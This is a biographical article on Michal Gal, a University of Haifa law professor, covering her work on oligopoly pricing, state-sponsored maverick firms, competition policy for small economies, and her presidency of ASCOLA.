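# The career of Michal Gal, scholar of competition law, algorithms and data

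## Education and first research, to 2002

Michal S. Gal is a professor of law at the University of Haifa in Israel. She is known for her work on two questions in competition law, which Americans call antitrust law. The first is how small economies should regulate competition, which she treated at length in *Competition Policy for Small Market Economies* (2003). The second, which she has studied since about 2016, is how data and algorithms affect markets. According to the University of Toronto's biographical page *Michal S. Gal*, she was until recently president of the Academic Society for Competition Law (ASCOLA), an association of more than 600 competition researchers worldwide.

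### Price fixing and the oligopoly problem

Competition law bans cartels, in which rival firms agree on prices or share out customers. It also restrains single firms that abuse market power and stops mergers that would harm competition. Market power is a firm's ability to keep prices above the competitive level without losing so many customers that the higher price becomes unprofitable. For example, the only grocer on an island may have a good deal of market power, while a grocer on a street full of grocers has almost none.

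When all the sellers in a market agree on a price, they can act like a monopolist, selling less and charging more. Some buyers who were willing to cover the product's cost then go without it. Kaplow (2024) describes the rule against price fixing as the least controversial prohibition in competition law, but finds far less consensus on what price fixing is.

The trouble comes with oligopoly, a market with so few sellers that each takes the others' likely reactions into account. Prices there can stay high although nobody has agreed to anything. Sagi, in *The Oligopolistic Pricing Problem* (2008), reviews the economic models that try to explain this. In the oldest, which Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838, each firm chooses its most profitable output on the assumption that its rivals' output is fixed. If there are n firms with identical costs, the result is:

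(P − MC) / P = 1 / (n × e)

Here P is the price, MC is the cost of producing one more unit, and e is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by one percent. If the elasticity is 2, the margin is 25 percent of the price with two firms and 5 percent with ten.

Real firms do not treat their rivals' behavior as fixed, so later economists modeled oligopoly as a repeated game among the same firms. Suppose n firms charge the monopoly price and share the monopoly profit equally, but will all cut their prices to cost permanently if anyone undercuts. A firm that undercuts takes the whole profit once and nothing afterwards, while a firm that holds its price keeps 1/n of the profit in every period. If δ is the value today of a dollar of next period's profit, holding the price is at least as profitable as undercutting whenever δ is at least 1 − 1/n. That threshold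 is 0.5 for two firms and 0.9 for ten. High prices are therefore easier to sustain when there are few sellers. They are also easier to sustain when sellers can see and respond to a price cut quickly, because future profit is worth nearly as much as present profit when the wait is short. Keeping prices high in this way, by watching and responding to rivals without an agreement, is called tacit coordination.

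Tacit collusion may hurt buyers as much as a cartel does, but the law generally treats it differently. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to a "contract," "combination" or "conspiracy," and as Sagi recounts, most courts hold that parallel pricing alone is none of these, even when the firms are obviously responding to each other. A plaintiff must also show a "plus factor," such as an exchange of price information or one manufacturer's announcement to its rivals that it intends to raise its price. The Supreme Court did accept, in a 1946 case against the leading tobacco manufacturers, that a course of dealing could prove a conspiracy without any formal agreement. But the general rule has lasted, and Gal (2017) wrote that tacit collusion was still not an "agreement in restraint of trade" under current law.

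One reason for the rule is that it is hard to say what the firms should have done instead. The antitrust scholar Donald Turner, whose argument Bunda (2006) summarizes, held that high parallel prices arise naturally in a concentrated industry where each seller knows what the others are doing. A judge can order firms to stop meeting, but can hardly order them to ignore their rivals. Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, disagreed. He argued that sellers who restrict output because they expect their rivals to do the same have had a meeting of minds, and that economic evidence should be enough to make them pay damages. Sagi objects that such evidence is often equivocal, and that courts would end up supervising prices, which they are poorly equipped to do. Breaking up the largest firms, which many antitrust scholars once favored, risks destroying the efficiency that made them large. By the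 late 1990s, when Gal was writing her doctorate, economists recognized oligopoly pricing as a harm, but lawyers had no accepted remedy for it.

### Tel Aviv, Toronto and New York

Gal studied law at Tel Aviv University and received her LL.B. magna cum laude in June 1993, according to her faculty page at the University of Haifa. She had clerked for Justice Shoshana Netanyahu at Israel's Supreme Court from March to November 1992.

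She earned a master's degree in law (LL.M.) in August 1996 and a doctorate in law in May 2000, both from the University of Toronto. Her thesis for each degree won the law faculty's Alan Marks Medal for the best graduate thesis, for 1995/6 and 1999/2000 respectively.

By the time she finished the doctorate, she had moved to New York, where she was a research scholar at Columbia University from 1998 to 2000. According to Competition Policy International's *Michal Gal*, a biography from about 2008, before Haifa she was also associate director of New York University (NYU)'s Advanced Certificate Program in Law and Business and a visiting scholar at its law school. Haifa appointed her assistant professor in 2002. The author note for her 2003 book also lists her as an academic fellow of NYU's Center for Law and Business.

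### When enforcement goes wrong: the Nielsen case

The first journal article on Gal's Haifa publication list concerned a Canadian dispute over supermarket data. A.C. Nielsen sold a market-tracking service that used checkout-scanner records to show manufacturers and retailers how products were selling. Nielsen had exclusive contracts for this data with all the major grocery chains in Canada, so a competitor had nowhere to get the data it needed to offer the same service.

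The complaint came from Information Resources, Inc. (IRI), which the Competition Tribunal described as Nielsen's fierce rival in the United States. The Director of Investigation and Research, the official who then enforced Canada's Competition Act, took it up under section 79, on abuse of dominance. Musgrove (1995) explains in *Use and Abuse of Dominance* that Parliament had introduced this provision in 1986 to replace a criminal offense of monopolization that had done little to control how firms behaved. In the *Notice of Application*, the Director asked the Tribunal to stop Nielsen from signing contracts that kept suppliers of scanner data from making it available to others, and from enforcing such terms in its existing contracts.

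Nielsen replied that IRI had been the first to try exclusive contracts with Canadian retailers, and that the Director had defined the market too narrowly. The Tribunal ruled against Nielsen on August 30, 1995. *Canadian Competition Law and Policy Developments* (1995) reports that the Tribunal found Nielsen controlled the business in question and had engaged in a practice of anti-competitive acts that substantially lessened competition. In its *Consolidated Order*, the Tribunal also took account of IRI's promise not to sign exclusive contracts with Canadian retailers if Nielsen could not. Without that promise, a ban on Nielsen alone might have let IRI gain exclusive access to the same data.

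Gal's article *The Nielsen Case* appeared in the *Canadian Business Law Journal* in 1998, though her faculty page dates it to 1997. Its full title includes the question of whether competition was restored. The authority had won the case, but Gal was concerned that enforcing competition law only in part can itself have anti-competitive effects. This was an unusual criticism, since the more common worry is that weak enforcement leaves some harm in place.

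*Harmful Remedies* (Gal, 2000) gave the idea a general form. Scholars of law and economics usually worry that courts will condemn harmless conduct or miss harmful conduct. Gal examined a third mistake, in which a court correctly identifies anti-competitive conduct but chooses a remedy that harms competition. Her examples came from contracts. The prevailing advice was to strike out the offending clause and keep the rest, provided that this did not change the nature of the contract. Gal argued that in most cases courts should invalidate the whole contractual relationship.

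The milder remedy could fail. If a court deletes the exclusivity clause from a ten-year supply contract, for example, the supplier may legally sell to others, but the price, volumes and length of the contract still reflect a bargain in which it sold to one buyer. Those terms may leave it little reason or capacity to deal with anyone else. The drawback of Gal's rule is that it also removes lawful and useful terms on which the parties may have relied.

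### Electricity after restructuring

At Toronto, Gal also studied industries that governments were opening to competition. In 1996 she published a chapter on electricity and natural gas in Ontario, and in 1998 a chapter with Michael Trebilcock, a Toronto law professor, on how to keep the owner of a network from extending its monopoly into neighboring markets. Their *Market Power in Electricity Industry Restructurings* (1999) covers electricity at greater length.

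Governments had long treated electricity as a natural monopoly, an industry in which one firm can supply the market more cheaply than several. New technology then reduced the advantages of size in some parts of the business, and many countries began to split up their electricity companies and rely more on markets. Trebilcock and Gal argued that market power might now matter more than ever, even as the old monopolies were broken up. Transmission and distribution, the wires that carry power across the country and into homes, remained natural monopolies whatever the market rules. If the owner of the wires also owns power stations, it has a reason to give its own stations better access than their competitors get.

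Generation has its own problem, because electricity users barely cut back when the wholesale price rises. Five sellers might look like a reasonable number, but Cournot's formula gives a margin of 40 percent of the price for five equal generators and a demand elasticity of 0.5.

The subject soon became urgent. Wholesale electricity prices in California rose tenfold between December 1999 and December 2000, as Hieronymus (2002) notes, and other American states grew more cautious about deregulation. A price jump does not prove that anyone used market power, since a shortage of electricity also raises prices. But broader doubts about restructuring persisted, and the Stanford economist Wolak later set out to explain why its results had been so disappointing, particularly in the United States.

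### The maverick proposal

The law does little to stop a handful of generators, or any other oligopoly, from keeping prices high by watching one another, unless they have an agreement. To address this, Gal proposed in *Reducing Rivals Prices* (2001), published in the *Stanford Journal of Law, Business, and Finance*, that the government leave the existing firms alone and introduce a competitor. She called oligopoly pricing one of the most important market imperfections in modern capitalism, and a surprisingly under-regulated one.

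In competition policy a "maverick" is a firm that upsets the cozy behavior of its rivals, usually by cutting prices. Southwest Airlines and T-Mobile are familiar American examples. Such firms normally appear by luck. Gal wanted the state to be able to supply one, and the plan works in this order:

1. The government identifies an oligopoly that meets certain market conditions and supports a maverick in it for a limited time.
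2. The maverick sets its prices at or near the competitive level. Its aim is the welfare of consumers, or of society as a whole, where an ordinary firm would aim for profit.
3. The other firms have to choose. They can match the maverick's prices, or they can keep their own prices up, lose a great deal of money and perhaps leave the market.
4. Once firms know that the government can do this, the threat may be enough to bring prices down without any intervention.

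In the repeated game, the maverick has to be an unusual kind of firm. An ordinary oligopolist does not undercut its rivals, because retaliation would cost it its share of future profits. A firm that seeks lower prices across the market instead of those profits has nothing to lose from retaliation, which helps to bring prices down.

Suppose four firms sell a product for $15. Three of them can make it for $10, and the fourth needs $11. A maverick arrives and charges $10.50. The three efficient firms can match that price and still earn 50 cents a unit, down from $5. Buyers who were willing to pay $12 now get the product, which reduces what economists call allocative inefficiency. The fourth firm loses money at the new price and must cut its costs or close. High prices can keep a producer in business even if it is too small to reach the lowest possible cost. Gal expected the plan to also reduce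 the waste that comes from plants and firms of the wrong size.

The plan's advantage over Posner's approach is that nobody has to prove collusion, and no court has to decide what a firm was thinking when it set its price. But the government still has to know roughly what the competitive price is, and it has to pay for a firm large enough to affect the market. If the maverick can serve only a tenth of the demand, its rivals can let it sell out and keep charging everyone else $15. Once the maverick leaves, the old prices may return unless the firms believe that the government would intervene again. Gal herself discussed the plan's costs and limitations, and accepted that rivals might leave the market. Sagi criticizes a different scheme, in which oligopolists would have to commit themselves to published prices for a long period, because it could drive firms out and leave consumers facing a monopoly.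 The same objection applies to a subsidized maverick. Sagi's own solution needs no public money. When one oligopolist cuts its price by at least 20 percent, the law would freeze its rivals' prices for six months, so that the price cutter could win their customers before they responded.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that one aggressive seller can change a market. In *Maverick*, Engel and Ockenfels first tested how participants divided money between themselves and others, then had them compete in a laboratory oligopoly. Those who had shown a preference for doing better than others bid more aggressively, which disciplined the incumbent firms. But these mavericks acted on their own preferences, so the experiment does not show whether a government could create a maverick or run it well. Almost two decades after Gal's article, Gal and Petit (2020), in *Radical Restorative Remedies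 for Digital Markets*, still counted subsidies for competitors among the "untested" remedies for those markets. Gal later adapted the idea of a maverick to pricing software in *Limiting Algorithmic Coordination* (2022).

Gal's other work from this period is also concerned with plants and firms of the wrong size. This concern matters most where the whole market has room for only a few efficient producers. In *Size Does Matter*, also from 2001, Gal argued that the size of an economy necessarily affects which competition policy is best for it.

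## Competition rules for small economies, 2001 to 2014

In *Size Does Matter*, Gal observed that most writing on competition policy dealt with large economies, and argued that its assumptions did not necessarily hold in small ones. Many countries were adopting competition laws at the time, usually modeled on American or European law. Her book *Competition Policy for Small Market Economies*, which Harvard University Press published in 2003, applied this argument to monopolies, oligopolies and mergers.

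Economists had long regarded small economies as a class of their own. But in a lecture in Barbados in February 2006, also called *Size Does Matter*, Gal said that nobody before her had seriously tried to work out the consequences for competition law. This was a little unfair to earlier work. The reading list that she drafted for the OECD's *Small Economies and Competition Policy* (2003) includes a 1970 article by Michael Shefer on monopoly laws for small economies and two papers by Shyam Khemani on merger policy in Canada. (The OECD, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is an association of mostly rich countries.)

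### What makes an economy small

Gal defined a small economy as an independent jurisdiction that can support only a few competitors in most of its industries when serving its own demand. She set no population limit, because the size of a market also depends on where people live and on trade. A scattered population can divide a large country into several small local markets, which is partly why she counted Australia as small. Trade can enlarge a market. Andorra and Monaco have few inhabitants, but Gal treated them as parts of larger markets because their economies are so closely tied to their neighbors'. Even with lower tariffs, high freight costs still separate some local markets in the Caribbean from the rest of the world.

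The argument rests on minimum efficient scale, the smallest output at which a producer reaches its lowest average cost. In Gal's Barbados example, that output is 10,000 units. If the country buys 20,000 units, it has room for two efficient firms, and if it buys 10,000, it has room for one. If it buys 15,000, two equal firms would each fall 2,500 units short of the efficient size, while a single firm would reach it but have no competitor.

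Small economies therefore tend to have concentrated industries. They also have high barriers to entry, since a newcomer to the 20,000-unit market would need half of all sales to match its rivals' costs. Skilled workers and raw materials may be scarce as well.

Firms in small economies also often produce less than the efficient amount, even when the market has room for it. Gal's two firms might each settle at 9,000 units. Either could cut its costs by growing, but tacit coordination can make it more profitable for both to stay at that level. Each unit then takes more resources to make than it would at the efficient level.

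As evidence, Gal cited a comparison of twelve industries in 1970, which showed a striking correlation between the size of a country's market and the share held by its three leading firms. The OECD accepted the point about scale but noted that many such studies date from when trade barriers were higher. It also warned that a market's boundaries often differ from a country's borders. A country with a single steelmaker can still have a competitive steel market if imports are cheap.

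### The rules that follow

A small economy often has to choose between having more firms and having more efficient ones, a trade-off that large economies can usually avoid. Most of Gal's advice follows from this dilemma.

She argued that small economies should make efficiency the main goal of their competition law. Some countries also want the law to protect small businesses or spread wealth. A large economy can often do this with little loss of efficiency, because breaking up a monopoly that has no real cost advantage both lowers prices and disperses ownership. In a small economy, protecting small firms may mean keeping producers in business that will never reach an efficient size. Gal left some room for fairness. In Barbados she said that the case for allowing a merger is much weaker if all the gains go to the firms' owners, and that developing countries should consider whether those owners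 are foreign.

The difference is clearest in merger rules. Authorities often screen mergers with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares. Gal's example was a market with four firms at 20 percent each and two at 10 percent. If the two smallest merge, the index rises from 1,800 to 2,000, which made such a merger presumptively harmful under American guidelines. That presumption may be reasonable in the United States, where firms in such a market have probably already reached an efficient size. In a small economy, the two smallest firms may need to merge to reach that size. Gal recommended that small economies set much higher thresholds and weigh lost competition against lower costs case by case.

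According to Nogami's *Competition Policy for Small Market Economies by Michal S. Gal* (2004), a review of the book, Gal preferred to do that weighing under a total welfare standard, which counts firms' profits as well as consumers' gains. Suppose a merger cuts the cost of a product from $10 to $9, but the merged firm raises the price from $10 to $11 and sales fall from 20,000 units to 19,000. Consumers lose about $19,500 and the firm gains $38,000, so a total welfare test would approve the merger and a consumer welfare test would block it. Gal wanted taxes and social programs to handle redistribution, which is a less convincing answer in a country where those work badly.

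Gal supported strict rules against cartels, but thought that authorities should judge agreements between rivals to produce or distribute jointly by their effects. She borrowed an example from the competition lawyer Richard Whish, in which Caribbean rum producers compete hard at home but face high distribution and marketing costs abroad. A joint venture could make exports affordable, though it might also lead the producers to stop competing at home. Gal gave priority to the export gains, and suggested asking the producers for concessions on domestic prices.

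If the law lets firms grow and merge more easily, competition authorities have to watch them more closely afterwards. Gal therefore wanted strict treatment of monopolies that shut out rivals without offsetting benefit, since newcomers are less likely to displace a dominant firm in a small economy. She also urged care with remedies, because a penalty that drives one firm out of a market with room for only two leaves a monopoly.

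Other scholars of small states took up parts of Gal's work. Briguglio (2015), in *Competition Law and Policy in Small States*, used her argument that a ban on price discrimination can backfire in an oligopoly, because a discount to one customer may begin to undermine a price that all the sellers would otherwise maintain.

### Criticism from the OECD and Bruce Owen

The OECD prepared its paper as background for a meeting of its Global Forum on Competition in February 2003. The principal author was Beatriz Boza, a former head of Peru's competition authority. Gal shared the page proofs of her book, drafted the summary of the literature and explained her definition to the authors. She was not one of them, and they criticized her work at some length.

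One complaint was that the definition is hard to apply, because somebody would have to examine thousands of a country's markets to find out whether most are concentrated and hard to enter. The definition might even cover China, where local governments had protected local firms, and Indonesia, with its many islands. The OECD also suspected that Gal overstated how much her advice differed from good practice in large economies, which were already paying more attention to efficiency.

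Boza disagreed with Gal on more practical grounds, because weighing each case on its merits takes economists and data that a poor country may not have. Boza preferred simple presumptions that left officials little discretion, even if that sacrificed some efficiency, partly because small businesses might then support the new law. Gal agreed that presumptions could improve enforcement overall, but still put efficiency first.

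Owen, a Stanford economist and former chief economist of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was more favorable in *Imported Antitrust* (2004), calling the book "delightfully clear and remarkably sensible." He thought Gal had shown well how to tailor competition rules to an economy, although he found much of the advice equally good for large economies.

Owen found less in the book about markets that cross borders. Some kinds of steel are sold in a world market, but a competition authority has power only in its own country and mostly protects consumers there. He did not blame Gal for this, because he thought the problem was probably intractable.

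Owen was more critical of her treatment of legal systems, which he thought she had "almost entirely neglected." Competition law works mainly through what firms expect courts and officials to do, so the same statute can have different effects in different countries. In the United States, for example, victims of price fixing can recover three times their losses. Owen argued that even if this rule deterred price fixing by exactly the right amount there, it would quite likely fail in a country where everyone understood the judges to be corrupt.

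### Borrowed laws and shared authorities

Gal's 2007 article dealt with Israel's copying of the European rule on abuse of dominance, and a 2010 article with the economist Jorge Padilla examined why countries follow one another's laws. *Merger Policy for Small and Micro Jurisdictions* (Gal 2012) draws on both. A country that copies an established law saves the cost of designing one and can use the long record of court decisions that comes with it. Foreign firms that already know the rules may also be more willing to sell there. But the copy can fail if officials cannot do the economic analysis or lack the means to collect information, if courts give little weight to expert decisions, or if politicians interfere.

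This addresses much of Owen's criticism, because it makes courts and agencies part of the design of the law. It deals less directly with whether people expect the courts to enforce a new law, which Owen had suggested using surveys to find out. Gal's analysis mostly compares the costs of wrong decisions with the costs of making better ones.

In her 2009 article *When the Going Gets Tight*, Gal looked for institutional solutions to scarce enforcement resources. In the 2012 paper, she suggested that very small economies combine the competition authority with the regulator of industries such as utilities, as Guernsey had done, and ask for foreign technical help with the most important mergers.

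Another article in 2010 dealt with regional agreements, which come closest to Owen's problem of borders. Montserrat, with about 5,000 people, cannot justify a competition authority of its own, but it can share one with other Eastern Caribbean states. A group of countries can also make a more credible threat against a foreign company. Gal acknowledged in 2012 that most of these agreements did not yet work efficiently, but gave joint enforcement by Jersey and Guernsey as an exception.

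Even a successful regional agreement would not solve what Owen considered the deeper problem, that national authorities disregard foreign consumers. Gal generally takes this as given, and some of her advice relies on it. She notes that a merger of two domestic firms may benefit the local economy by reducing competition between them abroad and raising their revenues, but she does not count the higher prices foreign buyers pay.

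### Advice to governments and international bodies

According to her Haifa faculty page, Gal was a non-governmental adviser to the International Competition Network (ICN), a voluntary network of competition authorities, from May 2002 to 2012. A 2022 OECD speaker biography still lists the role as current. She also consulted for the OECD and for UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development. According to a US Department of Justice workshop biography, she advised these organizations on competition law in small and developing economies, and also helped several small economies, which are not named, frame their laws. According to her faculty page, Israel's Supreme Court often cites her work in competition cases, but the page does not identify any decisions.

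The Barbados lecture shows Gal's advice more clearly. The country's Fair Trading Commission, then in its first years, hosted her while Caribbean governments were discussing a joint competition commission. Gal approved of Barbados's merger test, which asks whether real efficiencies outweigh the harm to competition. She recommended that new authorities in developing countries start with easy cases, especially cartels, and take on merger review after gaining experience. They could also require firms to justify conduct that looked anti-competitive, and teach consumers and suppliers to watch for abuses. This advice was closer to Boza's position than the book had been.

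Gal also pointed out that small countries had some bargaining power in international talks. So many of them required advance notice of mergers that the combined paperwork had become a serious cost for multinational firms, most of which came from large economies.

### Mergers in small and micro economies

The 2012 paper won an Antitrust Writing Award for the best paper on mergers. George Washington University, which co-organizes the awards, dates the prize to 2013, but according to the faculty page, the awards' steering committee chose the paper in 2014 as the best written in 2013. The manuscript is from 2012, when Gal presented the work at a Swedish Competition Authority conference.

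Gal's analysis of merger rules starts from the risk that the authority will block a harmless merger or allow a harmful one. The authority can reduce these errors only by spending more on information and procedure. In a small economy, both the harm from errors and the expense of reducing them tend to be high. Blocking a merger may keep firms from ever reaching an efficient size, while allowing it may create market power that no new competitor will erode. A thorough review also takes up a larger share of a small budget.

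Two mergers show how differently small countries treat deals that cut costs but reduce competition. In 2011 New Zealand approved a merger of its only two wool-scouring companies, which clean wool after shearing. The expected price rise was at least 5 to 10 percent, but the authority concluded that savings in production, administration and storage outweighed it. In 2012 an Israeli tribunal rejected a merger of the country's only two makers of aluminum cans because the savings would not reach consumers as lower prices. Gal thought the Israeli approach too extreme. She also found a flaw in New Zealand's approach, which counted benefits anywhere in the economy but harm only in the markets where competition suffered.

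The paper also extends her earlier work to conglomerates, groups that own firms in many industries. In 2009 Israel's 16 largest conglomerates accounted for almost half the market value of all Israeli firms. Conglomerates that face each other in many markets may avoid competing hard in any of them, because competing hard in one can bring retaliation in another. A merger can therefore do harm even if the two firms have no products in common. In 1998 Columbus Capital sought to buy Koor Industries, whose firms produced 7 percent of Israel's GDP. As a condition of the deal, the competition authority required the merged group to cut its ties with the other large conglomerates.

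Gal defines micro-economies as those that have at most 200,000 people and are not absorbed into a larger neighbor's economy. She cites an estimate that a competition authority needs five to seven professionals per million inhabitants, which would give a country of 200,000 about one professional. She advises against a national merger law for micro-economies with fewer than 50,000 people and recommends that they join a regional agreement.

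Gal gives the example of a market with two radio sellers, each of which sells 500 radios a year and makes a profit of 2,000 euros. If they merge and raise prices, their joint annual profit rises from 4,000 to 5,000 euros. That is a 25 percent increase, but the extra 1,000 euros a year adds up to only 5,000 euros over five years, which would not pay for much of an investigation.

One of her solutions is to review mergers only in a short list of markets on which the rest of the economy depends. Freight is an obvious candidate on an island. Jersey's authority refused to approve a merger of two freight companies as first proposed because it would have concentrated the harbor's suitable warehouse space. The parties then sold a warehouse to another operator. Gal recognized that firms would lobby to stay off the list and wanted the regulator to state its economic reasons for any exemption. Mergers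 in the listed markets would still get the case-by-case weighing she had recommended in 2003.

Mergers between foreign companies are harder to control. If a small country tries to block one, the companies may stop selling there, which could hurt its consumers more than the merger would. Gal usually advises accepting the merger and regulating what the merged company does locally, where a practical remedy exists. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, for example, Israel's competition authority insisted on an independent distributor for the ice cream, with access to any new products. Gal thought many small authorities still spent too much effort on foreign deals they could not stop. Most of the mergers Jersey had examined were international, and it had prohibited none of them.

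## Posts at Haifa, the ASCOLA presidency and visiting appointments

Gal developed most of her work on small economies while rising through the University of Haifa's law faculty. The university lists her as an assistant professor from 2002 to 2006, an associate professor from 2007 and a full professor since 2011. She was also associate dean and director of advanced studies from 2009 to 2012.

### Two research bodies at Haifa

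According to the same faculty page, Gal has directed the Forum on Law and Markets since 2008. A biography that Competition Policy International published at about that time lists her as the Forum's co-director, so she may have shared the job at first. It also lists her as director of the faculty's Law and MBA program.

The Haifa Center for Law and Technology describes itself as the first center in Israel to study how law and technology affect each other. It holds workshops and conferences, and offers courses on subjects such as intellectual property, cybersecurity, big data and online dispute resolution. It also aims to bring academics together with inventors, businesses and policymakers, so that new laws on technology are based on research.

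Michael Birnhack and Niva Elkin-Koren founded the Haifa Center for Law and Technology, according to its *People* page. They must have done so by 2007, when Birnhack moved to Tel Aviv University. Elkin-Koren, who later wrote with Gal about software that shops for consumers, also moved to Tel Aviv.

Gal later became the Center's director, but neither her faculty page nor the Center's staff page gives the dates. The author note in her *Algorithmic-facilitated Coordination* (2017), written for an OECD meeting that June, mentions only the Forum. In October 2019, Gal and Dahan's *Legal Obstacles to Private Enforcement of Competition Law* (2019) named her as the Center's director. She probably took over between June 2017 and October 2019, unless the 2017 note left the Center out.

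By 2024 she seems to have been sharing the position. Gal and Padilla's *A General Framework for Analyzing the Effects of Algorithms* (2024) calls her co-director but doesn't say who shared the role. In October 2026 the Center listed Daniel Benoliel as director and Gal as a faculty member who heads the Forum. Her faculty page still named her as director. Its publication list included a paper from October 2025, so someone had evidently updated the list without correcting the biography above it.

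### Private lawsuits

Gal kept working on general questions of enforcement while she directed a technology center. Her 2019 article with Rivi Dahan, a lawyer, is about private lawsuits by victims of competition offenses, which can cost offenders more than public fines do. Gal and Dahan cite a study of the 60 largest private cartel cases in the United States, in which the firms paid about $33 billion in compensation and about $11.7 billion in fines.

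Companies can use contracts to keep such cases out of court. Suppose a cartel overcharges a million customers by $20 each, and a lawsuit costs $500. No customer will sue alone, though the total harm is $20 million. A class action solves this by combining the claims, but a standard contract may require each customer to arbitrate separately. In 2013 the US Supreme Court enforced such a clause against a restaurant that accused American Express of abusing its monopoly power. Gal and Dahan disagreed with this approach and argued that the law should prohibit terms that make it practically impossible to bring a competition claim.

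Gal and Dahan were much less keen on private lawsuits over excessive prices. European law forbids dominant firms to charge unfair prices, but nobody has found a reliable test for when a price becomes unfair. Competition authorities have responded by bringing few cases. Private plaintiffs have no reason to show the same restraint, and courts have to hear the cases they bring. Gal and Dahan feared that the resulting uncertainty would discourage firms from investing in new products. Gal had also argued in her earlier work on remedies that enforcing competition law can itself do harm.

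### President of ASCOLA

Gal's most prominent office was the presidency of ASCOLA, the association of competition scholars. The society celebrated its twentieth anniversary in 2023, according to CREATe, a research center at the University of Glasgow. It has regional chapters, including a Swiss one (CIPCO, *ASCOLA Swiss Chapter*), and gives an annual prize for the best paper by a junior scholar.

ASCOLA's main activity is a yearly conference, which selects papers by peer review. According to Podszun (2024), in *Conference Debriefing (42)*, reviewers who did not know the authors' names chose 72 papers from about 150 submissions for the 2024 meeting.

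Gal joined ASCOLA's executive committee in December 2006 and its steering committee in May 2010. She became president in 2016. By 2019 the steering committee had three members: Gal, Rupprecht Podszun (a Düsseldorf law professor) as vice president, and Peter Picht of Zurich as treasurer.

The society's membership grew by roughly half in the last four years of Gal's presidency. Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's *Prof Podszun* put it at more than 400 in 2019. The university's *Prof. Podszun re-elected as Vice Chair of ASCOLA* gave a figure of about 500 two years later, and there were over 600 members by the end of her presidency in 2023. These figures start in 2019, so they do not show how much the society grew in her first three years, from 2016.

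The main new policy of her presidency was a declaration of ethics that requires ASCOLA members to disclose their funding. Many competition scholars do paid work for companies, and someone reading an article defending a large technology firm may want to know whether that firm paid the author. ASCOLA's general assembly unanimously approved the declaration at NYU in 2018, as Chillin'Competition's *JECLAP endorses ASCOLA’s Declaration of ethics* (2018) reported. Ioannis Lianos, who later headed Greece's competition authority, led the committee that worked on it, so he deserves much of the credit.

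The declaration also encourages journal editors and referees to disclose possible conflicts of interest, and universities to adopt their own disclosure policies, according to an interview in ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. ASCOLA cannot force anyone outside the society to follow these suggestions. The *Journal of European Competition Law & Practice* endorsed the declaration within months, and an author of the Chillin'Competition blog updated his profile with a promise to follow it.

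Scholars who never join the society are free to ignore it. Podszun gave an example from the 2024 conference, where the head of Germany's competition authority praised two economists whose work had influenced a German law on digital platforms. Podszun noted that both had taken money from large technology companies but neither belonged to ASCOLA. He says Lianos still insists that the society should do more.

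Gal also led ASCOLA through the pandemic. In June 2020 it held its annual conference online for the first time, with a website at the University of Haifa. The program lists Gal as opening three days of panels, including a debate between the economists Steven Salop and Dennis Carlton (ASCOLA, 2020). The 2021 conference, with about 100 talks, was also online. After the society returned to meeting in person, Gal chaired a plenary session on how not to present a paper, according to a later ASCOLA program.

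Gal's last conference as president, in Athens in 2023, was the largest the society had held, with 38 panels and about 150 participants. Bostoen, Karg and Thepot (2023) wrote in *Conference Debriefing (36)* that she had made the society "bigger and better." Their account is affectionate and also calls her "Queen President," but the membership figures support the claim that the society grew.

On June 30, 2023, ASCOLA's general assembly elected Podszun to succeed Gal as president at its Athens meeting, according to Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's *International Association of Competition Lawyers Elects Professor Podszun as President*. The assembly also chose five vice presidents, including Picht, who continued to manage the finances.

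Several biographies are out of date. A 2024 OECD speaker page lists Gal as the society's chair, and her faculty page and the Center's staff page still listed her as president in 2026. Her author note in the paper with Padilla gives her term as 2016 to 2023, which agrees with the reports from Athens.

### Visiting posts and advisory boards

Gal has held visiting posts in North America, Europe, Asia and Australia. Most of the dates below come from her faculty page.

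| Institution | Position | Years |
|---|---|---|
| New York University | Global Hauser Visiting Professor | 2006, 2007 |
| Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods, Bonn | Visiting scholar | 2006 |
| Georgetown University | Dean's Visiting Professor | 2007–2008 |
| University of Melbourne | Visiting professor | 2009, 2015 |
| Catholic University, Lisbon | Visiting professor | 2009, 2016 |
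| National University of Singapore | Distinguished Visitor, and visiting professor in NYU's program there | 2010, 2012 |
| Sciences Po, Paris | Visiting researcher | 2015 |
| Columbia University | Visiting professor | 2016 |
| Weizenbaum Institute, Berlin | Research fellow | July 2022 |
| University of Chicago | Visiting professor | No date available |
| Bocconi University, Milan | Visiting professor | No date available |
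| University of Toronto | Visiting professor | No date available |

The Toronto appointment took Gal back to the university where she had earned her doctorate. The University of Toronto does not date the appointment, but its biography of her mentions an honor from April 2024, so the biography was written or revised after that. The University of Melbourne's *Professor Michal S Gal* also lists her as a senior fellow in its law master's program.

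Gal pursued her newer interests during her Berlin fellowship at the Weizenbaum Institute, which studies digital society. She belonged to a research group on the rules that data markets need, and one of her projects there compared how the laws of the European Union, the United States, China and Israel affect the flow of data.

In September 2007, Gal joined the advisory board of the American Antitrust Institute, a Washington research and advocacy group that favors stronger competition enforcement. The institute lists her among its international advisors, though her official biographies often call her a "board member."

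She took her earliest position of this kind in July 2002, on the international advisory board of a consumer antitrust institute at Loyola University Chicago. In 2009 she became an academic partner of a center for Asian competition law at Hong Kong Polytechnic University and joined two more advisory boards, one of them for a project on competition law in the Middle East. She has also served on the scientific committee of a center for digital society at the European University Institute in Florence.

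### Honors for her work as a whole

In 2004 Gal won the Zeltner Prize, an Israeli award for young researchers. In 2007 the business newspaper *Globes* named her one of Israel's ten most promising young legal researchers, based on a survey of leading legal scholars.

*Global Competition Review*, a trade publication for competition lawyers, listed Gal among the leading women in the field. Her faculty page gives the date as May 2009, but her Melbourne and Florence biographies give 2013. The publication may have listed her twice, or one of the dates may be wrong.

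In 2019 Gal received the University of Haifa's highest research award, for best senior researcher. In October 2022 *Global Competition Review* named her one of the 25 most influential competition academics in the world, on a list that covered both lawyers and economists.

The University of Zurich gave her an honorary doctorate in April 2024. According to the university's *Honorary Doctorates for Four Women and Three Men*, its law faculty credited her with identifying threats to economic freedom in an increasingly digital world, proposing solutions, and helping to strengthen international competition law.

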